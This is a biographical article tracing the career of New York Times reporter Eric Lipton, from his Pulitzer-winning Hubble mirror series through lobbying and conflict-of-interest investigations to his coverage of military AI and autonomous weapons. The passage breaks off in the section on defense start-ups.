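# Eric Lipton: a career in investigative reporting, from the Hubble telescope to AI and conflicts of interest

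## From local newspapers to the September 11 attacks, 1987–2003

Eric Lipton (born 1965) is an American investigative reporter in the Washington bureau of *The New York Times*. Most of his work concerns private money and government decisions, including lobbying, regulation, military contracts, and public officials' outside business. In recent years he has also covered artificial intelligence, writing about the Pentagon's interest in weapons that attack without a human decision, Elon Musk's companies, and officials whose relatives had business ties to buyers of AI chips, the advanced processors that train and run AI systems. His AI reporting documents who held which office, who paid whom, and what the government decided in the meantime.

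Much of Lipton's reporting concerns conflicts of interest, situations in which an official's decisions could benefit the official's own finances, family or associates, whether or not they do. A reporter can establish a conflict from ownership records and a calendar, but needs much more evidence to prove that an official changed a decision for money.

The University of Vermont's *Eric Lipton*, a short profile of him as an adviser to its Center for Community News, credits him with three Pulitzer Prizes. Newer accounts credit him with four, for 1992, 2015, 2017 and 2026, the last of which came after the profile. Neither count means that the judges named Lipton individually each time, because some Pulitzers go to named reporters and others go to a newspaper's staff for a package of stories. The Pulitzer Prizes' *1992 Pulitzer Prizes*, the official list for that year, includes both kinds. The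 award for explanatory journalism went to Robert S. Capers and Eric Lipton of the *Hartford Courant*, and the one for spot news went to the staff of *Newsday* for covering a subway derailment.

Lipton's 1992 and 2015 prizes name him, though he shared one of them; the 2015 prize was for stories on the lobbying of state attorneys general. The 2017 prize, for coverage of Russia's covert operations abroad, and the 2026 prize, for coverage of the Trump family's business dealings, are staff prizes, and he was one of several reporters with bylines in each package. If staff prizes count, the usual total of four may be too few. It leaves out the 2002 prize for public service, which the *Times* won for its "Nation Challenged" package. According to SNAC's *Lipton, Eric*, a biography drawn from the New York Public Library's guide to his papers, that package included stories he wrote with his colleague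 James Glanz.

### Vermont to Hartford

Lipton was editor-in-chief of the *Vermont Cynic*, the student newspaper at the University of Vermont, and graduated in 1987 with a degree in philosophy and history. He has said the philosophy department was where he had to learn to think. In a talk that the university quoted when he won his second Pulitzer, he told students that his honors thesis was "one of the hardest things I did in my life". He told Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, that as a reporter he has always been interested in "understanding the narrative that emerges from the breaking news itself".

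A few months after graduating, Lipton found a job at the *Valley News*, a small daily in Lebanon, New Hampshire. In 1989 he moved to the *Hartford Courant* in Connecticut. The next year, the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror, which had been made at a Connecticut factory, was found to be flawed, embarrassing NASA.

### The Hubble mirror

The space shuttle Discovery carried the Hubble Space Telescope, a project that had cost about $1.5 billion, into orbit on April 24, 1990. On June 21 the project's manager announced that the telescope had a major optical flaw. This was a local story for the *Courant* because Perkin-Elmer had made the main mirror in Connecticut, grinding it in Wilton and polishing it in Danbury. The paper soon reported on the instrument that turned out to be responsible. In a *Courant* story that the Roanoke Times (1990) reprinted on July 22, Abe Offner, a retired Perkin-Elmer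 scientist, was almost certain that the fault lay in a measuring instrument he had designed, which investigators had not yet tested.

A board under Lew Allen, director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, set out the cause that November in NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990). Perkin-Elmer had polished the 2.4-meter glass mirror precisely but to the wrong shape, leaving it too flat away from the center. The defect measured about 2.2 micrometers, or millionths of a meter, according to *Test Equipment, Shim Washers, And A 30 Year Old Space Telescope* (2020), an article on Hackaday, a site for engineering hobbyists. That is a small fraction of the width of a hair, but the board put the error at ten times the permitted tolerance.

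A mirror with this fault has spherical aberration. Light that strikes near the rim focuses at a different point from light that strikes near the middle, so no adjustment can bring all of a star's light together. The specification required 70 percent of that light to fall within a circle 0.1 arcsecond in radius (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In orbit, the same share spread over a circle with seven times the radius.

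The makers did not notice because their main measuring device had the same error built into it. A telescope mirror of Hubble's type has a subtle curve, deeper than a simple sphere in some places and shallower in others, which is hard to check. Opticians therefore use a null corrector, a set of small optical parts that bends the test light so that a correctly curved mirror looks like a plain sphere. They measure, polish away the high spots and measure again until no difference remains, so the mirror can only be as accurate as the null corrector. Perkin-Elmer built a new kind for Hubble, with two small mirrors and a lens, and its expected precision helped the company win the contract. The distances between the parts had to be accurate to within 10 micrometers. When the board measured the device in 1990, the lens was 1.3 millimeters out of place, 130 times that allowance.

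William Jefferys, an astronomer who worked on the telescope and attended many days of the reviews, explained how this happened in posts to an internet discussion group, preserved as *Hubble's mirror* (Jefferys and Spencer, 1992). The technicians positioned the lens using a metal rod of precisely known length and located the rod's end with a laser. The cap over that end had a small hole and a black outer coating, so that the laser would reflect only from the rod beneath. A fleck of the coating had come off, and the laser reflected from the bare spot, 1.3 millimeters beyond the end of the rod. The technicians mistook this reflection for the rod's. The lens then did not fit where the measurement put it, so they filled the gap with ordinary metal washers.

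The washers were the first warning, and two more came from instruments. To line up the apparatus, Perkin-Elmer used a device that imitated the reflection of a perfect mirror, and with it in place the new null corrector showed a clear error. An older type of null corrector, made only of lenses, also showed the error when the company used it to measure the curvature at the center of the finished mirror. Perkin-Elmer's staff attributed both results to faults in the checking instruments, which they considered less accurate than the new null corrector.

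The evidence that had been dismissed still existed in 1990. Perkin-Elmer had kept the null corrector essentially as it was when the mirror was made, and on July 22, 1990, the board repeated the test with the imitation mirror. The pattern of light was almost identical to one that investigators found in an employee's notebook, dated June 22, 1982.

### Money, deadlines and the Courant series

Perkin-Elmer won the work in 1977 partly on price. It bid about $70 million, according to Hackaday, while Eastman Kodak bid $105 million because it planned to make two mirrors and test each against the other. Assembly Magazine's *Remembering the Assembly--and Repair--of the Hubble Space Telescope* describes the winning bid as a deliberate underbid on a cost-plus-fee contract, in which the government covers a contractor's expenses and adds a fee. NASA flew Perkin-Elmer's mirror but still had the company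 hire Kodak to make a backup. Kodak checked the backup with two null correctors of different designs, and the board had "every reason to believe" that it was the right shape.

Polishing finished in April 1981, and the last test followed in February 1982. Those were the worst months of the program. The estimated cost of Perkin-Elmer's contract had risen several-fold, the schedule had slipped, the sensors meant to keep the telescope pointed at its targets had serious problems, and the project was at risk of cancellation. A full test of the assembled telescope at the required precision would have cost about as much as the optical assembly itself. NASA later conceded that a much cruder test, which nobody ran, could have revealed an error this large.

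Cost largely explains why nobody ran certain tests, but it is a weaker explanation for why people neglected results they already had. For that, the board pointed to how Perkin-Elmer had organized the work. The division that made the mirror had no outside technical supervision. Some of its own people worried about the conflicting measurements, but the scientists who could have interpreted them testified that they never knew about the measurements. NASA had accepted a plan that relied on one instrument and had not followed the work closely. John Mangus, a NASA optics specialist on the board, told the *Courant* that engineers had felt discouraged from taking problems to their superiors, as they had before the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Builder to Share Blame in Final Report on Hubble Flaws* carried his remarks to a national readership.

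Jefferys and Henry Spencer of the University of Toronto argued about whether another test would have helped. Jefferys thought the three instruments were too alike to count as independent checks. He wrote that a cheap test of another kind would have exposed the error, as would a plastic ruler held against the misplaced lens. Spencer replied that two of the three instruments had already revealed the error and nobody had believed the results. In his view, only a picture taken through the whole telescope would have been impossible to dispute. Jefferys largely conceded this point and agreed that the tests had lacked "visibility" to people outside the workshop, who would have insisted on an explanation.

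Capers and Lipton published their series, "Hubble error: Time, money and millionths of an inch", in 1991. The board had already established how the flaw occurred, so the reporters' task was to explain how a skilled company and a national agency had let it through. Jefferys recommended the series for its "gory detail" on how the lens came to be in the wrong place. He had witnessed the reviews and was well placed to judge the technical account, but his praise is weaker evidence that the series assigned blame fairly. The Pulitzer judges honored the series for its wider argument, writing that it "illustrated many of the problems plaguing America's space program".

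Lipton was 26 when he won, and the telescope was still out of focus. Shuttle astronauts installed corrective optics in December 1993. The mission directly involved more than 1,200 people, according to the award the team received, as Tatarewicz reports in *The Hubble Space Telescope Servicing Mission*. Perkin-Elmer agreed to repay $15 million to avoid a lawsuit, according to Hackaday. Hughes Aircraft, which had bought the Danbury division in 1989, paid another $10 million, which it called a gesture of goodwill.

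### Washington and New York

In 1994 Lipton joined *The Washington Post* as a local reporter. He covered the end of Marion Barry's time as mayor of Washington and the start of Anthony Williams's. In 1998 he wrote a series on New York City's garbage, most of which at the time went by truck to landfills in Virginia, part of the *Post*'s home territory. The series made him a finalist for the Livingston Award, a prize for young journalists.

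He moved to *The New York Times* in 1999 and covered Mayor Rudolph Giuliani from City Hall. In September 2001 the paper assigned him to write only about the attack on the World Trade Center, and he stayed on the subject for two years. His early stories were about the clearing of debris at the site and the slow effort to recover and identify the remains of the dead.

Lipton often worked with James Glanz, a science reporter with a doctorate in astrophysical sciences from Princeton. On the morning of the attacks, before either tower fell, editors assigned Glanz to find out how the buildings stood up. Glanz's training in physics and Lipton's knowledge of the city government suited a story that was partly about engineering and partly about public decisions. Their articles were finalists for the 2002 Pulitzer in explanatory journalism, the category Lipton had won ten years earlier.

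The piece that affected him most was another collaboration, "Fighting to Live as the Towers Died", which the *Times* published on May 26, 2002. It reconstructed what happened to people trapped on the upper floors. Lipton and four colleagues gathered e-mails, messages and recollections of phone calls, and fitted them together floor by floor. One man wrote to ask for news from outside before he climbed onto a ledge at Windows on the World, the restaurant near the top of the north tower. A woman described a colleague hitting useless sprinkler heads with his shoe. A husband went over the family's insurance policies with his wife and then told her the floor was groaning beneath him.

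Len Lear, who interviewed Lipton for the *Chestnut Hill Local* in 2015, wrote, somewhat loosely, that the reporters spoke to 157 of at least 353 people who had heard from someone in the towers. The sources were uneven because e-mails survived as sent, while most calls survived only in the memories of the people who answered, which the reporters were collecting months later. Comparing many accounts was the best available check, since those from the same floor could support or correct one another. "It's probably the most important piece I ever worked on," Lipton told Lear. He said he had found the work depressing, but it let families see what had happened to the people they lost. Two of his co-authors, Jim Dwyer and Kevin Flynn, later expanded the story into a book, *102 Minutes*.

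Lipton and Glanz wrote a different book, *City in the Sky: The Rise and Fall of the World Trade Center*, which came out in 2003. It grew out of a history of the towers they had produced for *The New York Times Magazine* for the first anniversary of the attacks, and the paper gave Lipton eight months' leave to work on it. The book covers half a century, compared with less than two hours in the May article. It begins in the 1950s, when the banker David Rockefeller first proposed the project, and follows the buildings through their design, construction, working life and destruction. The design history is relevant to any account of the collapse because the engineers had decided decades earlier what would hold the towers up.

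The New York Public Library now holds both men's research files. Lipton's date from 1945 to 2003, and the earliest predate construction by about twenty years.

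## Washington reporting on lobbying and regulation, 2004–2022

Lipton moved to the *Times*'s Washington bureau in 2004 to cover terrorism and homeland security. The Department of Homeland Security was about a year old, and he was among the first reporters to cover it full-time. He reported from Indonesia after the December 2004 tsunami. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, he spent weeks in Louisiana and Mississippi, reporting on the failures of the government's response and on waste and fraud in the aid that followed. He also wrote about the department's spending, including billions of dollars for airport screening equipment and Coast Guard ships. In December 2006 he reported that the estimated cost of the Coast Guard's plan to replace most of its fleet had grown from $17 billion to $24 billion. The first step was to lengthen old patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet, but the first eight developed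 hull cracks and other faults, and the Coast Guard took them out of service.

Lobbying gradually became Lipton's main subject, and in 2014 he published several long investigations into it. In January he followed members of Congress to ski resorts in Colorado and Utah. A 2007 law barred lobbyists from giving lawmakers gifts of almost any value, so the lawmakers' political committees paid for the food and rooms with money that lobbyists and executives had donated. In September he, Brooke Williams and Nicholas Confessore reported that foreign governments had given or promised American research groups at least $92 million in four years. Norway had agreed to pay one group, the Center for Global Development, $5 million to persuade American officials to double spending on a foreign aid program. Lawyers who read the documents thought the center might have broken the law on registering as a foreign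 agent. Its chief operating officer said "Yikes" when the reporters showed him the emails. Executives at other research groups insisted that donors had no say in what their scholars concluded.

The series on state attorneys general, "Courting Favor", ran from October to December. The series and the earlier stories, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *The New York Times, by Eric Lipton*, together won the 2015 prize for investigative reporting. The staff of *The Wall Street Journal* also won in that category, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2015 Pulitzer Prize winners and finalists* (2015).

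### How companies reached the attorneys general

A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer, usually elected, and can sue companies on the public's behalf. In the 1990s more than 40 of them joined forces against the tobacco industry and won a $206 billion settlement. Cases against Microsoft, drug makers and mortgage companies followed. These cases gave companies good reason to court attorneys general. Few rules restricted this lobbying, because most state lobbying laws covered attempts to influence legislation and did not mention attorneys general.

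The lobbying usually started with campaign money. Each party has an association of attorneys general that can take unlimited corporate contributions and pass them on to candidates. For $125,000, a company could join a Republican club whose members spent days with the attorneys general at beach resorts, away from the officials' staff. A large donation could also buy a seat on a conference panel. Many companies sent someone the official already knew, often a former attorney general or deputy. This was a case of the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the industries it regulates or buys from. Once they had access, the lobbyists might ask the official to drop an investigation, settle on easier terms, or sign a letter to federal regulators that the company's own lawyers had drafted.

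Lipton's opening example was Chris Koster, the Democratic attorney general of Missouri. At a fund-raising weekend in Santa Monica in 2013, a lawyer from the firm Dickstein Shapiro told Koster that his office was investigating her client, the distributor of the caffeinated drink 5-Hour Energy. Koster, who had not known this, phoned his staff, and by the end of the weekend he had pulled Missouri out of the investigation, which involved more than 30 states. He said that he used the drink himself and had thought the investigation lacked merit. Both he and the lawyer confirmed the account.

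Koster's office settled a drug-marketing case with Pfizer, another Dickstein client, for $750,000, at least $350,000 less than Missouri would have received by joining the other states. Koster said that a staff lawyer had missed the deadline to join and that this had weakened his negotiating position. But Oregon, which has fewer people, also negotiated alone over one of the drugs and got $3.4 million. The missed deadline does not explain this gap, but the gap does not prove that Pfizer's donations got it a smaller settlement, since the two states' cases may have differed in other ways.

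The third story in the series was about lawyers who sue companies. Private firms proposed a case to an attorney general, paid most of the costs and kept a share of the winnings, typically 20 percent. In Mississippi, such firms had earned $57.5 million in two years under Jim Hood, a Democrat who had taken $395,000 in campaign contributions from trial lawyers over a decade. Hood's office denied any connection between the two. The lawsuits had brought the state $400 million. Nationally, more than three quarters of the plaintiffs' firms' donations went to Democrats, so the series did not blame only one party or only corporate defendants.

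Some readers thought the stories picked on one law firm. Above the Law (2014), a legal news site, complained that Lipton had made a villain of Dickstein's Bernard Nash, who had not written the campaign finance laws or stopped states from passing stricter ethics rules. The criticism of tone is fair, but the stories also covered the missing rules at length and named several of Nash's competitors.

### Scott Pruitt and Devon Energy

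The series' best-documented case was in Oklahoma. In September 2011 William Whitsitt, who ran government relations at Devon Energy, an oil and gas company, emailed a draft letter to the chief of staff of Scott Pruitt, the state's Republican attorney general. The letter, which Devon's lawyers had written for Pruitt to send to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), accused the agency of greatly overestimating air pollution from new gas wells. "We have no pride of authorship," Whitsitt wrote, inviting changes. Pruitt's staff changed 37 of the 1,016 words, copied the text onto state letterhead and sent it to Washington with his signature, as Lipton reported in *Energy Firms in Secretive Alliance With Attorneys General* (2014). "Outstanding!" Whitsitt wrote in October, pleased with the timing because a meeting with the EPA and the White House was days away.

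Devon drafted another letter in late 2012, this time to President Obama, opposing a proposed rule on hydraulic fracturing on federal land. Pruitt and Governor Bobby Jindal of Louisiana signed it.

A state was also a valuable ally in court. Federal judges give states "special solicitude" when deciding who has the right to sue, so a case with a state as plaintiff is less likely to be dismissed on those grounds. Producers who wanted to challenge the Interior Department over endangered species could have sued alone, but they brought in Pruitt to lead. In early 2013 the energy lobbyist Andrew Miller, a former attorney general of Virginia, helped bring together attorneys general from nine states and energy executives in Oklahoma City. A week later, lawyers from the offices of 19 attorneys general set up a task force. They listed the main federal environmental measures and decided which state was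 best placed to watch each one and, if necessary, try to block it.

Pruitt was also raising money from the same companies. He was president of the Republican Attorneys General Association for two years, and Devon was one of its most important financial supporters. The association collected $16 million in 2014, nearly four times its total for 2010. It had set up a separate fund that could take anonymous donations of any size. One workday afternoon in 2012, Pruitt's chief of staff asked Devon to help recruit the oil industry's main trade group as a member. Oklahoma law forbids officials to solicit political contributions on state time, but Pruitt's spokesman suggested she might have been "taking a late lunch".

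Lipton said in Fresh Air's *In Trump's Government, The 'Regulated Have Become The Regulators'* (2017) that Pruitt had sued the federal government over environmental rules at least 14 times while attorney general.

Pruitt's defense was that he went to the energy industry for facts about how a federal rule would affect Oklahoma, and that he was upholding the state's right to govern itself. His office told Lipton that what mattered was "the content of the request not the source". His views were popular in a state that depends on oil and gas, and he had campaigned against "one-size-fits-all" rules from Washington in 2010, a year before the Devon letter. The emails establish who wrote the letters and that Pruitt did not tell the recipients, but not that money changed his mind. He might well have opposed the same rules without it. David Frohnmayer, a Republican former attorney general of Oregon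 who reviewed the documents, made a narrower complaint that is harder to answer. He objected that Pruitt had used a public office to vouch for a private company while hiding who had written the words.

After the 2016 election, Donald Trump nominated Pruitt to run the EPA, and Lipton's story became a central subject of the confirmation hearing. On the eve of the Senate vote, a judge ordered Pruitt's old office to release thousands more emails, but the Senate confirmed him before they came out. The emails ran to more than 7,000 pages, according to *The Pruitt Emails*, a commentary by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The commentary described long-standing working relationships between Pruitt's office and the companies, which fits Lipton's account, though the group opposed Pruitt's policies.

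Pruitt promised to stay out of the lawsuits he had filed against the EPA, which he now ran, but he could still change the rules at issue in them. NRDC reported that on March 2, 2017, he withdrew an EPA request for emissions data from oil and gas companies, one day after attorneys general and governors from 11 states, including Oklahoma, had asked him to.

### Records, hotels and the "ecosystem of influence"

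Lipton spent more than nine months reporting on the attorneys general. He told Seven Days that interviews and donation records "weren't going to give us the true story", because they could show who knew whom but not what anyone had asked for. So in May 2014 he sent public-records requests to about 25 states for emails between particular lobbyists and the attorneys general or their senior aides. The requests were specific enough for offices to search for the emails. When offices refused, he appealed or reworded the request. It helped that attorneys general are generally their states' authorities on open-records law and teach the rest of the government about transparency.

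The requests produced 6,000 to 8,000 pages, depending on the account. Lipton took over a library in the *Times*'s office and sorted the pages into piles. "It was almost as if the open-records responses were writing the story," he said in a ProPublica podcast interview, *The Times's Eric Lipton on DC's Ecosystem of Influence*. The *Times* published hundreds of the original pages with notes, in date order, so readers could check his reporting against them and reporters elsewhere could find local stories.

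He also went to the resorts, including the Hotel del Coronado near San Diego, where the Republican association was meeting. The *Times* paid $2,500 a night for the cheapest room in the private section. Lipton arrived unshaven, in sunglasses and a baseball cap, and eavesdropped by the pool and at the bar for two days. His cover failed when a photographer he had hired began taking pictures of the officials playing volleyball, and security guards told him to leave. Before publication, he went back to everyone he planned to name and told them what he had seen and heard, giving them a chance to dispute it. This mattered more than usual because they had not known a reporter was listening.

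Lipton called the whole practice disturbing but said "the key for me was where it affected outcomes". In the ProPublica interview he argued that the traditional registered lobbyist was becoming less important than the wider "ecosystem of influence", the campaigns in which corporations pay others to speak for them, often without disclosure. The research groups that took foreign money and the attorney general who signed Devon's letter both fit that description, and in each case the audience in Washington could mistake the message for independent advice.

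The series' effects are less clear than its methods. In its letter nominating the series for the Pulitzer, the *Times* credited it with investigations in four states and a vote by the National Association of Attorneys General to stop accepting corporate sponsorship. ABA Journal's *Proposals would curb lobbyist influence on state attorneys general* described a smaller step, in which an executive committee of the association voted to refuse sponsors for one annual event. The magazine's account is probably more reliable, since the nomination letter was written to win a prize.

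### "The Perfect Weapon" and the 2017 prize

In December 2016 Lipton, David Sanger and Scott Shane published "The Perfect Weapon: How Russian Cyberpower Invaded the U.S.", an account of Russia's interference in that year's presidential election. Much of it concerned missed warnings. When an FBI agent called the Democratic National Committee in September 2015 to report that hackers had broken into its network, the switchboard transferred him to the help desk, where a technician was not sure the caller was really an agent.

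The story was part of a series, "Russia's Dark Arts", that won the 2017 Pulitzer for international reporting. RFE/RL's *New York Times Wins Pulitzer For Reporting On Putin's Power Plays* noted how timely the subject had become after American intelligence agencies concluded that Moscow had tried to help Trump win. The series covered much more than the election, and the judges cited its reporting on assassination, online harassment and the planting of incriminating evidence. Lipton was one of three reporters who accepted the award for the staff, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *The New York Times Staff*.

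Trump's lawsuit against the Pulitzer board concerns a different award, the 2018 prize for national reporting, which the *Times* and *The Washington Post* won jointly for coverage of Russian interference and its connections to Trump's campaign and administration. Trump wrote to the board in 2021 demanding that it "strip" the papers of the prize, according to Semafor. The Pulitzer Prize Board (2022) responded to this and other complaints by commissioning two independent reviews, and let the award stand. Trump sued its members for defamation later in 2022. The case was still pending in 2026, when the board members asked a Florida judge to make Trump hand over evidence or pause the suit until he left office, according to AlterNet's *Put up or shut up*.

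### The first Trump term

In November 2016, before Trump's inauguration, Lipton and five colleagues examined the Trump Organization's interests abroad, in countries including the Philippines, Turkey, India and Brazil. A foreign government that controlled permits or had ties to Trump's local partners could now do favors for the American president's company, and his foreign policy could affect the value of its deals. Lipton also covered the company's hotel in Washington.

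Trump turned over management of his company to his sons but kept his financial interest in it. The conflict-of-interest rules for other federal employees do not apply to the president. Walter Shaub, head of the Office of Government Ethics, publicly objected to the arrangement. The office had about 70 employees and advised federal agencies on those rules. Two days before leaving the job in 2017, Shaub told Lipton in an interview that Congress should extend the rules to the president and give the office the power to demand documents. Lipton reported on the Trump family's business again during Trump's second term.

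Lipton reported on what he called the regulated becoming the regulators at federal agencies. Trump had dropped an Obama-era ban on lobbyists joining agencies they had recently lobbied, but kept a two-year ban on their working on the same issues. Officials could be exempted from the second ban by an ethics waiver, which is written permission to work on matters that may affect their own financial interests or, as in these cases, those of former employers and clients. The White House at first refused to publish the waivers. The *Times* and ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, compared government hires with lobbying registrations to find people who would have needed one.

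Michael Catanzaro had lobbied for Devon Energy against limits on methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, before he joined the White House and helped write an order directing agencies to undo them. Lipton asked to see his waiver, and the White House declined. After the story ran, Shaub's office asked every federal agency for its waivers, and the White House's list included Catanzaro's. The stated reasons for granting it were his expertise and earlier government service. Lipton told Fresh Air that Catanzaro did have the expertise, and also thought some federal rules should go and the pace of regulation under Obama had helped provoke the backlash.

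His October 2017 story about Nancy Beck was the fullest account of one such appointment. Beck had been a senior executive at the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association, and had helped lead its efforts to loosen the EPA's rules. Within weeks of submitting comments for the industry, she was helping to run the EPA program that decides which chemicals to restrict. The timing mattered because a 2016 law had led people to expect quick action on chemicals sold for decades without the EPA knowing how toxic they were. The agency gave Beck permission to keep dealing with her former employer. In Harvard Law School's *Transcript of CleanLaw Episode 11* (2019), Lipton said that people could think such moves good or bad, but "at a minimum those actions need to be public".

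In August 2017 Lipton and Roni Caryn Rabin reported that Scott Pruitt, the head of the EPA, had rejected his own scientists' advice to ban chlorpyrifos, a pesticide linked to developmental problems in children, after promising farming executives that he was listening to their pleas. In a press release, the EPA accused the reporters of "false facts". The agency did not dispute any specific claim in the story, according to *How Scott Pruitt's EPA is attacking journalists and stifling the media*, an article by the liberal watchdog group Media Matters.

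By 2018 the *Times*'s executive editor, Dean Baquet, wanted to know how the rollbacks had affected people's lives. Lipton, Steve Eder and John Branch spent a month or two choosing places where an effect might be visible, and published "This Is Our Reality Now" that December. California was the simplest case, because farm workers there were still being exposed to chlorpyrifos. In Texas the administration had excused nine coal plants from installing equipment to cut sulfur dioxide, but three of them had closed anyway for economic reasons. In West Virginia several weakened or abandoned rules affected one river, but water tests could not separate their effect from that of the decline in coal mining. Lipton told Harvard Law School that he thought progress on air and water was slowing under Trump, though he did not expect them to get dirtier. He expected a fall in EPA enforcement, which he had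 documented with Danielle Ivory, to be felt sooner than the rule changes.

In 2022 he helped report a *Times* investigation of the lobbying and business deals behind the spread of legal sports betting. He also reported that the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor, had given a Canadian company inside information that helped it choose one of the best sites in the Pacific. He kept covering the agency until August 2024, when its member countries voted to replace its leader.

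## Military AI, defense start-ups and Elon Musk, 2023–2025

Lipton began covering AI through his reporting on Pentagon spending. By 2023 he was covering what the military spent to prepare for a possible conflict with China, according to a speaker's biography from the UNC Institute for the Environment (2023). That year he visited the shipyard in Pascagoula, Mississippi, where Huntington Ingalls builds Navy destroyers for about $2 billion each. He also went to Bahrain, where the Navy was testing several dozen small uncrewed boats. Some could stay at sea for months with cameras running, and one could reach 90 miles an hour. Software helped sort their images and pick out possible threats for people to examine.

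In Fresh Air's *'NY Times' reporter details the struggle within the military to modernize*, in September 2023, Lipton said a year of the whole Bahrain operation cost less than the fuel for one destroyer. The comparison shows how small the trial was, but mostly unarmed patrol boats cannot do a destroyer's job, and Lipton said the Navy still needed both. The Navy's own war games had found that Chinese missiles would sink large ships sent near Taiwan, yet Congress kept giving shipbuilders billions more than the Navy requested. Lipton said so little money went to the boats partly because of lobbying. Huntington Ingalls had hired the former congressional leaders Trent Lott and Dick Gephardt, and lawmakers from shipbuilding states ran important committees.

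The other part was procedure. The Pentagon can take five years to plan a budget, ask Congress for the money, write requirements and hold a competition. The companies making the new boats were mostly start-ups that had finished products to sell and were living on investors' money. They called the wait for a large order the "valley of death", a phrase borrowed from drug development.

### The robot wingman

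"A.I. Brings the Robot Wingman to Aerial Combat", which the *Times* published on August 27, 2023, was about the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an experimental jet with no cockpit, built by the California company Kratos. People on the ground steer most large military drones, but software had begun to fly the Valkyrie. The software learned largely by practice, in millions of hours of simulation and then aboard a modified F-16 fighter. It first flew the Valkyrie on July 25, 2023, in a three-hour flight, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* (2023).

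The Air Force wanted such aircraft to accompany crewed fighters. As one approached enemy forces, its software would combine its sensor readings, identify threats and targets, and ask a human for permission before firing. The aircraft could also scout ahead or attack missile batteries too dangerous for a pilot to approach. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's Top Gun AI pairs F-16 fighter jet pilot*, which covers a later exercise with a piloted F-16, lists drawing enemy fire as another role, which makes sense only if the aircraft is cheap enough to lose.

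Lipton reported that the Air Force planned to build 1,000 to 2,000 of these aircraft, some for as little as $3 million each. That price was for the simplest kind, which might fly only one mission. A House estimate put the most capable at up to $25 million, about a third of the roughly $80 million cost of an F-35, the main new American fighter.

Lipton got his evidence from Pentagon officials and from the few test pilots who had flown beside the Valkyrie, whom he met at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. They talked about the difficulty of trusting software as a wingman. A fighter pilot learns to predict what a human wingman will do, but software does not black out in a tight turn and may choose a maneuver no person would attempt. Lipton told Fresh Air that building this trust would take "quite a number of years". Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told him that letting computers and sensors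 take human life crossed a moral line.

In May 2024, Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, publicly showed his confidence in the technology by riding in an F-16 flown by software. The jet reached more than 550 miles an hour and came nearly nose to nose with another fighter, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024). "It's a security risk not to have it," he said after landing. For its first batch of robot wingmen, the Air Force chose designs by Anduril, a start-up, and General Atomics, an established drone maker, over the Valkyrie. Both designs flew in 2025, and the Air Force planned to decide on production in its 2026 budget year. In January 2026, the Marine Corps hired Northrop Grumman and Kratos to develop a version of the Valkyrie.

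### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A Valkyrie that needs human approval before each shot falls outside this definition, even though software flies it. But getting that approval requires a radio link. Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023, many of them because Russian jamming had cut them off from their operators. One remedy is a drone that can finish its mission alone, and Lipton told Fresh Air that American weapons were also heading toward that kind of autonomy.

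Lipton covered the international debate over autonomous weapons in "As A.I.-Controlled Killer Drones Become Reality, Nations Debate Limits", published on November 21, 2023. Austria and other countries wanted a binding treaty. Some proposals would ban autonomous weapons that target people, while others would require "meaningful human control" and restrict where and for how long a weapon could operate. Supporters of limits argued that these weapons would misidentify targets and behave unpredictably. They also feared that governments would use force more readily when none of their own soldiers were at risk, and that machines reacting to one another could escalate a conflict before anyone intervened. Many of them thought a human being should make any decision to kill, however accurate the weapons were.

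The United States answered that the existing laws of war covered such weapons and that it was too early for new laws. It was asking other governments to endorse voluntary principles instead. Kendall was blunter, telling Lipton that a force that needed human approval for each decision would lose to one that did not, and that he did not expect adversaries to accept the same limit. According to Scientific American, supporters of the technology also argue that AI-assisted weapons could be more accurate than human-guided ones and so kill fewer civilians.

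Kendall's argument about speed is strong for uses such as shooting down incoming missiles, but weaker for attacks on buildings or people, where a few seconds may matter less. His doubt about adversaries is harder to dismiss, because nobody can tell by inspecting a drone from outside whether its software waits for permission. But that doubt is about enforcement, and if every government reasons this way, they will all build the weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* notes that the United States, Russia and others each justified their programs by the need to keep up with rivals.

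Lipton reported that the UN talks were unlikely to produce binding rules soon. Russia, Israel and Australia also opposed a new treaty, and China favored a definition so narrow that it would prohibit very little. The main negotiations, in Geneva, work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. UN News (2025) reported that the war in Ukraine had made the subject more urgent. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for a treaty by the end of 2026. The Geneva talks continued in 2026, ahead of a review conference that November. The United States, which had voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, voted against another in 2025.

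American policy does not require a person to approve each strike. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. This led to a commercial dispute in 2026, when Anthropic tried to rule out the use of its AI model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to WHYY's *AI and the future of warfare*, military officials said they would follow the law but would not accept a company's restrictions, and the Pentagon ended the contract. The United States was already testing fully autonomous weapons by then, according to Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026).

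Lipton spoke most fully in public about these weapons in the Fresh Air interview, where he called drones that make their own targeting decisions an "incredibly terrifying" way to fight. He said military leaders believed they had no choice, and grew nervous when he raised the subject because they knew the public was thinking of the *Terminator* films. They assured him that humans would stay "on the loop" and make the final decisions about targets. These promises differ, because a person "on the loop" usually supervises a machine and can stop it, but doesn't have to approve each attack as a person "in the loop" does.

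He has taken no public position on the treaty or on AI risk in general. He does use AI, and a reporting workshop listed under his name on Sessionize, a site for conference speakers, includes advice on searching one's own files with Google's AI tools.

### From the Pentagon to venture capital

The day after the Valkyrie story appeared, the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It had delivered hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Even so, the announcement showed investors that the Pentagon meant to buy from companies like theirs. Some of those investors had recently worked at the Pentagon.

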